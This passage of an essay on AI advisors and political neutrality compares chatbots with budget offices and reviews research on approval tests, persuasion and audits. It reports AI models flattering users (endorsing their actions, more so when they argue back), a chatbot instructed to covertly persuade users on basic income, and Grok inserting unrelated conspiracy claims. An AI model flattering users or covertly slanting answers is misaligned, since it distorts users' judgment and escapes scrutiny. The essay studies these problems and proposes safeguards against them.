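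They also have to decide whose views count. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position if enough people hold it, whether or not it seems plausible in the abstract. If an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have its view represented. Under this rule, an answer with room for five positions must include a view held by 20% of people, but an answer with room for two need not. The approval data don't determine k, so someone has to choose it. An honest broker similarly has to decide when to stop adding options.

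Equal approval has another drawback when one side has more power than the other. Critics of formal equality argue that treating the powerful and the powerless alike preserves the status quo. The researchers reply that their rule often helps the weaker side because it gives a minority's approval the same weight as a majority's. This is true when the weaker side is also the smaller one, but a small group can also be rich and well connected.

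### Approval and accuracy

Approval ratings are good evidence of whether an answer puts off one side, and so of whether people who disagree might keep using the same source. They are much weaker evidence of whether the answer is true, which is partly why the researchers chose questions about values. The researchers expect people to give lower ratings to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push models towards accuracy, but they leave testing this to future work.

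This check works only if participants can recognise a misleading claim. Suppose an answer said that a $17 minimum wage would lift two million people out of poverty and put three million out of work. CBO's estimates were 0.4 million and 0.7 million. Supporters might still approve of the answer because of the first figure, and opponents because of the second, so the approval gap could be zero even though both sides had been badly misled.

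An answer can also please both sides by being vague. "Economists disagree about job losses" is true, but it leaves out the size of the losses, which a legislator needs to know. Giving each side one paragraph could mislead readers when the evidence is lopsided, as the paired comments did in Koehler's experiment on false balance.

One participant who liked Gemini's answer about the minimum wage wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well." The rating can't show whether the answer described that harm accurately. To find out, researchers could ask specialists to check each answer's factual claims, and could then test what participants believe after reading it.

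## How AI systems differ from institutional advisors

Rules that suit a budget office or a civil service may work badly for an AI advisor that talks to millions of people in private. Some differences between them are reasons for the AI to be more reticent about value judgments than a public body. Others are reasons for it to be less reticent, or to use safeguards that public bodies don't need.

### Who asks for advice

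Institutional advisors mostly serve officials who have a mandate to decide and staff to check what they read. People who consult an AI advisor usually have no staff, and they often ask about their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with Claude and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they themselves should do. More than half of these were about health or careers. Politics came up much less often, in about 0.5% of American conversations in April and May 2026, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

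An advisor can speak more freely about personal decisions, because nobody has a better claim to make them than the person asking. Because Congress sets the minimum wage, CBO doesn't say whether it should rise. But users decide for themselves whether to take a job in another city, so an AI advisor can reason from a user's values without imposing them on anyone else. If the user cares most about living near their parents, the advisor might say that taking the job looks like a mistake.

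The values still have to come from the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations. In some, Claude called a person in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping the user work out what they wanted. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions.

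It is unclear how often people act on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites evidence that people report following AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute chats. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed people's behaviour when real rewards depended on it.

AI advisors should be more reticent about voting, because a vote is a personal decision that affects everyone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, from advancing in a top-two mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of a city council member, Nithya Raman. The goal was the voter's own, but the advice also depended on a forecast, because a vote for Bass would help keep Pratt out only if Bass was in danger of finishing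 behind him. A politician's staff would probably check that assumption, but a lone voter may not notice it. An AI advisor should therefore state the forecast and let the voter draw the conclusion.

### Flattery

A budget office gives every reader the same report, whereas an AI advisor can adapt its answer to please the person asking. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured it in 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

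Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. Those who talked to the flattering model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In another experiment, flattery had much the same effect on people's judgments whether they believed a person or an AI had written the reply, so labelling the advice as AI-generated would not have protected them.

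A reputation for neutrality can make flattery more harmful. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and that flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the advisor was objective. They also found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. Someone who admits to ignoring a sister's calls for a month and gets a sympathetic but noncommittal answer may conclude that they did nothing wrong. An AI advisor should therefore be less reticent about personal conflicts, and at least describe how the other person might see things.

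The experiments compared approval with criticism, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. Flattery may also matter less for political views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that AI systems told to weaken people's political views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, but systems told to strengthen those views had no such effect.

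Newer models may flatter less. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations in spring 2026 and in 25% of those about relationships. It reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship conversations half as often as its predecessor. An automated grader made by Anthropic produced these figures, so they are not comparable with those in Science. The same analysis found that Claude was twice as likely to flatter users who argued back.

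User ratings are a poor guide for reducing flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their judgment. Training models to maximise individual approval could therefore make flattery worse. The equal-approval test of neutrality avoids part of this problem because people on both sides of an issue rate the same answer.

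### The same lean in every conversation

A biased human advisor misleads only that advisor's clients, but a model's lean can recur in all its conversations. ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users, according to Sharma and colleagues. Suppose one in 20 of them asks about a certain policy, and the model's lean changes the minds of 1% of those who ask:

800 million × 0.05 × 0.01 = 400,000 people

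Now suppose that 1,000 human advisors spoke to the same 40 million people. Each advisor also changes the minds of 1% of clients, or 400 people, but is as likely to push them left as right. Most of these effects cancel out, so the typical net shift is about 400 × √1,000, or roughly 13,000 people. The model leans the same way in every conversation, so its net effect is about 30 times as large. This is a good reason for an AI advisor to be more reticent than an individual human expert about recommending a contested policy.

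The result depends heavily on the assumed 1%, and estimates of AI's persuasive power vary widely. The most striking estimates come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had people in the UK chat with a human or an AI, without telling them which, and measured how much each changed their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale.

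| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a further experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

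AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants largely could not tell true claims from false ones. An advisor that gives only facts can therefore still push people towards one side by giving many more facts for it. Checking claims for accuracy and, where the evidence allows, covering opposing positions in similar depth would be better safeguards than a ban on opinions.

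Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least.

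In these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fit the conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

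Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small shift. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that people rarely gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never saw it mentioned. But this is only part of the explanation, since participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets is probably also a weak argument.

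The experiment suggests that hidden persuasion is a smaller danger than open persuasion, although the covert version was following instructions to be subtle, and a company could train a model to be more forceful. Reticence therefore matters most when someone asks directly for a political opinion. Such requests are uncommon, at least on Claude. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of American conversations in late September 2026.

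### Answers that nobody else sees

Both parties in Congress can read a CBO estimate and criticize it. An AI advisor's answer usually goes to one person and may change with the wording of the question or with what the system remembers about the user. Nobody outside the company can examine the full record of answers, so a consistent slant could escape criticism, as the omissions in secret legal opinions did. The public data on Claude, for example, cover how often Americans discuss politics with it but not whether they get good answers.

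Independent auditors could guard against this problem by regularly putting the same questions to each system and publishing the answers. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could detect it by comparing new answers with old ones. More reticence would not solve the problem, because a biased choice of facts is no easier to spot when the advisor gives no opinion. Publishing people's conversations would be worse, since they contain details of illnesses, debts and marriages.

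Users are a less reliable check. Many could see something was wrong in May 2025, when Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. But participants in Velez and colleagues' study rated the covertly persuasive chatbot only 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale. Auditors could also miss a slant that appears only when a model has inferred a user's politics, so they would need test accounts with different conversation histories.

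### Who answers for the advice

Congress can question CBO's director about an estimate, and the law sets out what CBO must do. No comparable law sets out what ChatGPT or Claude must do as an advisor, and no named official signs its answers. The company that controls the system also has commercial interests, some of which concern the policies people ask about. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a non-profit that has studied guaranteed incomes as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Velez and colleagues cited this connection as one reason they chose basic income as their test.

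Users should know about Altman's role, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI slants its answers. When a developer has an obvious stake in a question, such as how strictly to regulate AI, its AI advisor should disclose that interest, be more reluctant to recommend a policy, and direct people to outside sources. Developers could also gain power without openly taking a side. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if rival campaigns all rely on the same few systems, the companies behind those systems can influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

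Companies that slant their chatbots' answers might lose customers, since participants in the covert persuasion experiment were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it. But companies have little commercial reason to correct flattery, because people preferred the models that flattered them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. These regulators would need some independence from ministers, who have punished statisticians for unwelcome figures and could similarly pressure companies over unwelcome answers.

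### What AI makes easier

An AI advisor is much easier to test for bias than a committee. A model can answer the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, with only one detail changed, such as which party proposed a bill.

Suppose a model calls a bill "costly" in 52% of its answers when Democrats propose it and 48% when Republicans do. With 50 answers for each party, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about ten points, so nobody could detect the bias. The four-point difference could be detected with 5,000 answers for each, because chance would then typically produce a gap of about one point.

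Companies already run smaller tests of this kind. Anthropic used more than 200 questions about the 2026 midterm elections, each with three variations, to check whether Claude would search the web for current information.

A company can also test a rule before anyone depends on it, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel wrote its best-practice rules only after the torture memos had caused harm. Anthropic tested its newer models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user, then checking whether the newer models stopped the flattery. It acknowledged that it could not tell how much of the improvement came from any one change in training. Such tests also cover only situations that someone thought to include. But they are a reason for AI advisors to be less reticent overall, because a company can try out fuller answers to contested questions and discard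 the ones that mislead people.

AI can also work through several value positions at little cost. From CBO's estimates for the $17 minimum wage ($238 billion gained by low-wage workers and $86 billion lost), an AI advisor could work out how much worse a lost dollar would have to be than a gained one for the losses to outweigh the gains:

238 / 86 = 2.8

On these figures, a legislator would favour the bill if they think a dollar lost by someone out of work matters twice as much as a dollar gained in a raise, but not if they think it matters four times as much. The calculation leaves out higher prices and lower business income, but the advisor could add those and repeat it with other weights.

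A computer can calculate the results for every combination of assumptions and show only the few that match the values a user chooses, which partly answers the objection that fully hedged advice would overwhelm its readers. To avoid flattering the user, the computer should also show at least one result based on values the user rejects.

### Advising assemblies and governments

Members of the UK's House of Commons already appear to use AI to help write speeches, according to Sharma and colleagues. In *Machine Advisors* (2024), the philosopher Petr Špecián considers a more formal role, asking whether AI could replace human experts as advisors to an elected assembly of several hundred members.

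Špecián's case for AI begins with the shortage of experts, which is worst in poorer countries. An AI advisor can answer every assembly member's questions at any hour, explain technical terms and combine findings from several disciplines, while a human expert might attend a hearing for an afternoon. It also has no career to protect and no lobbyist offering it money. Špecián accepts that AI sometimes invents facts, but he is more worried that developers will impose their own values on the assembly. Developers who train a model have to decide what it should do when goals such as helpfulness and avoiding harm conflict. If they make those decisions privately, they may influence choices that voters elected the assembly to make.

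Špecián thinks existing democratic procedures would limit the damage. Assembly members would consult the AI separately, debate what they had learned and then vote. Debate would expose many of the invented facts and hidden value judgments. Many of the remaining errors would be random, so they would tend to cancel out in the vote.

The argument about voting is weak if every member consults the same model. Any lean in that model would push hundreds of votes in the same direction, and counting the votes would not remove it. Špecián suggests using several models trained on different data and treating disagreement between them as a warning. Comparing models should catch many invented facts. But most of the models in the approval experiment shared a political lean, so agreement between models would be poor evidence that an answer was neutral.

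He also proposes having models argue against each other and write dissenting opinions, an idea he takes from Pamuk's work on expert committees. This would be easy to do and could show members which value judgments a recommendation relied on. However, an expert on a committee dissents because the majority's case didn't convince them, while a model will write a dissent whenever asked. Members could mistake a settled question for an open one unless each dissent came with an estimate of how many experts share it.

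Other proposals keep human experts involved. *AI tools as science policy advisers?*, from INGSA, an international network for government science advice, describes AI as potentially excellent at bringing scientific evidence together for policymakers, but only with safeguards and human oversight. As a simple safeguard, a government could make a named official responsible for any AI advice that ministers use, and publish the question, the model version and the answer. Because ministers have staff who could check the work, an AI advisor could set out and compare policy options more freely for them than for a member of the public.

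There is little direct evidence on whether AI would advise an assembly better than people do. Špecián wants researchers to compare human experts and AI in simulated assemblies, measuring both the accuracy of the advisors' forecasts and members' satisfaction. Satisfaction alone would be misleading, since people also preferred the models that flattered them.
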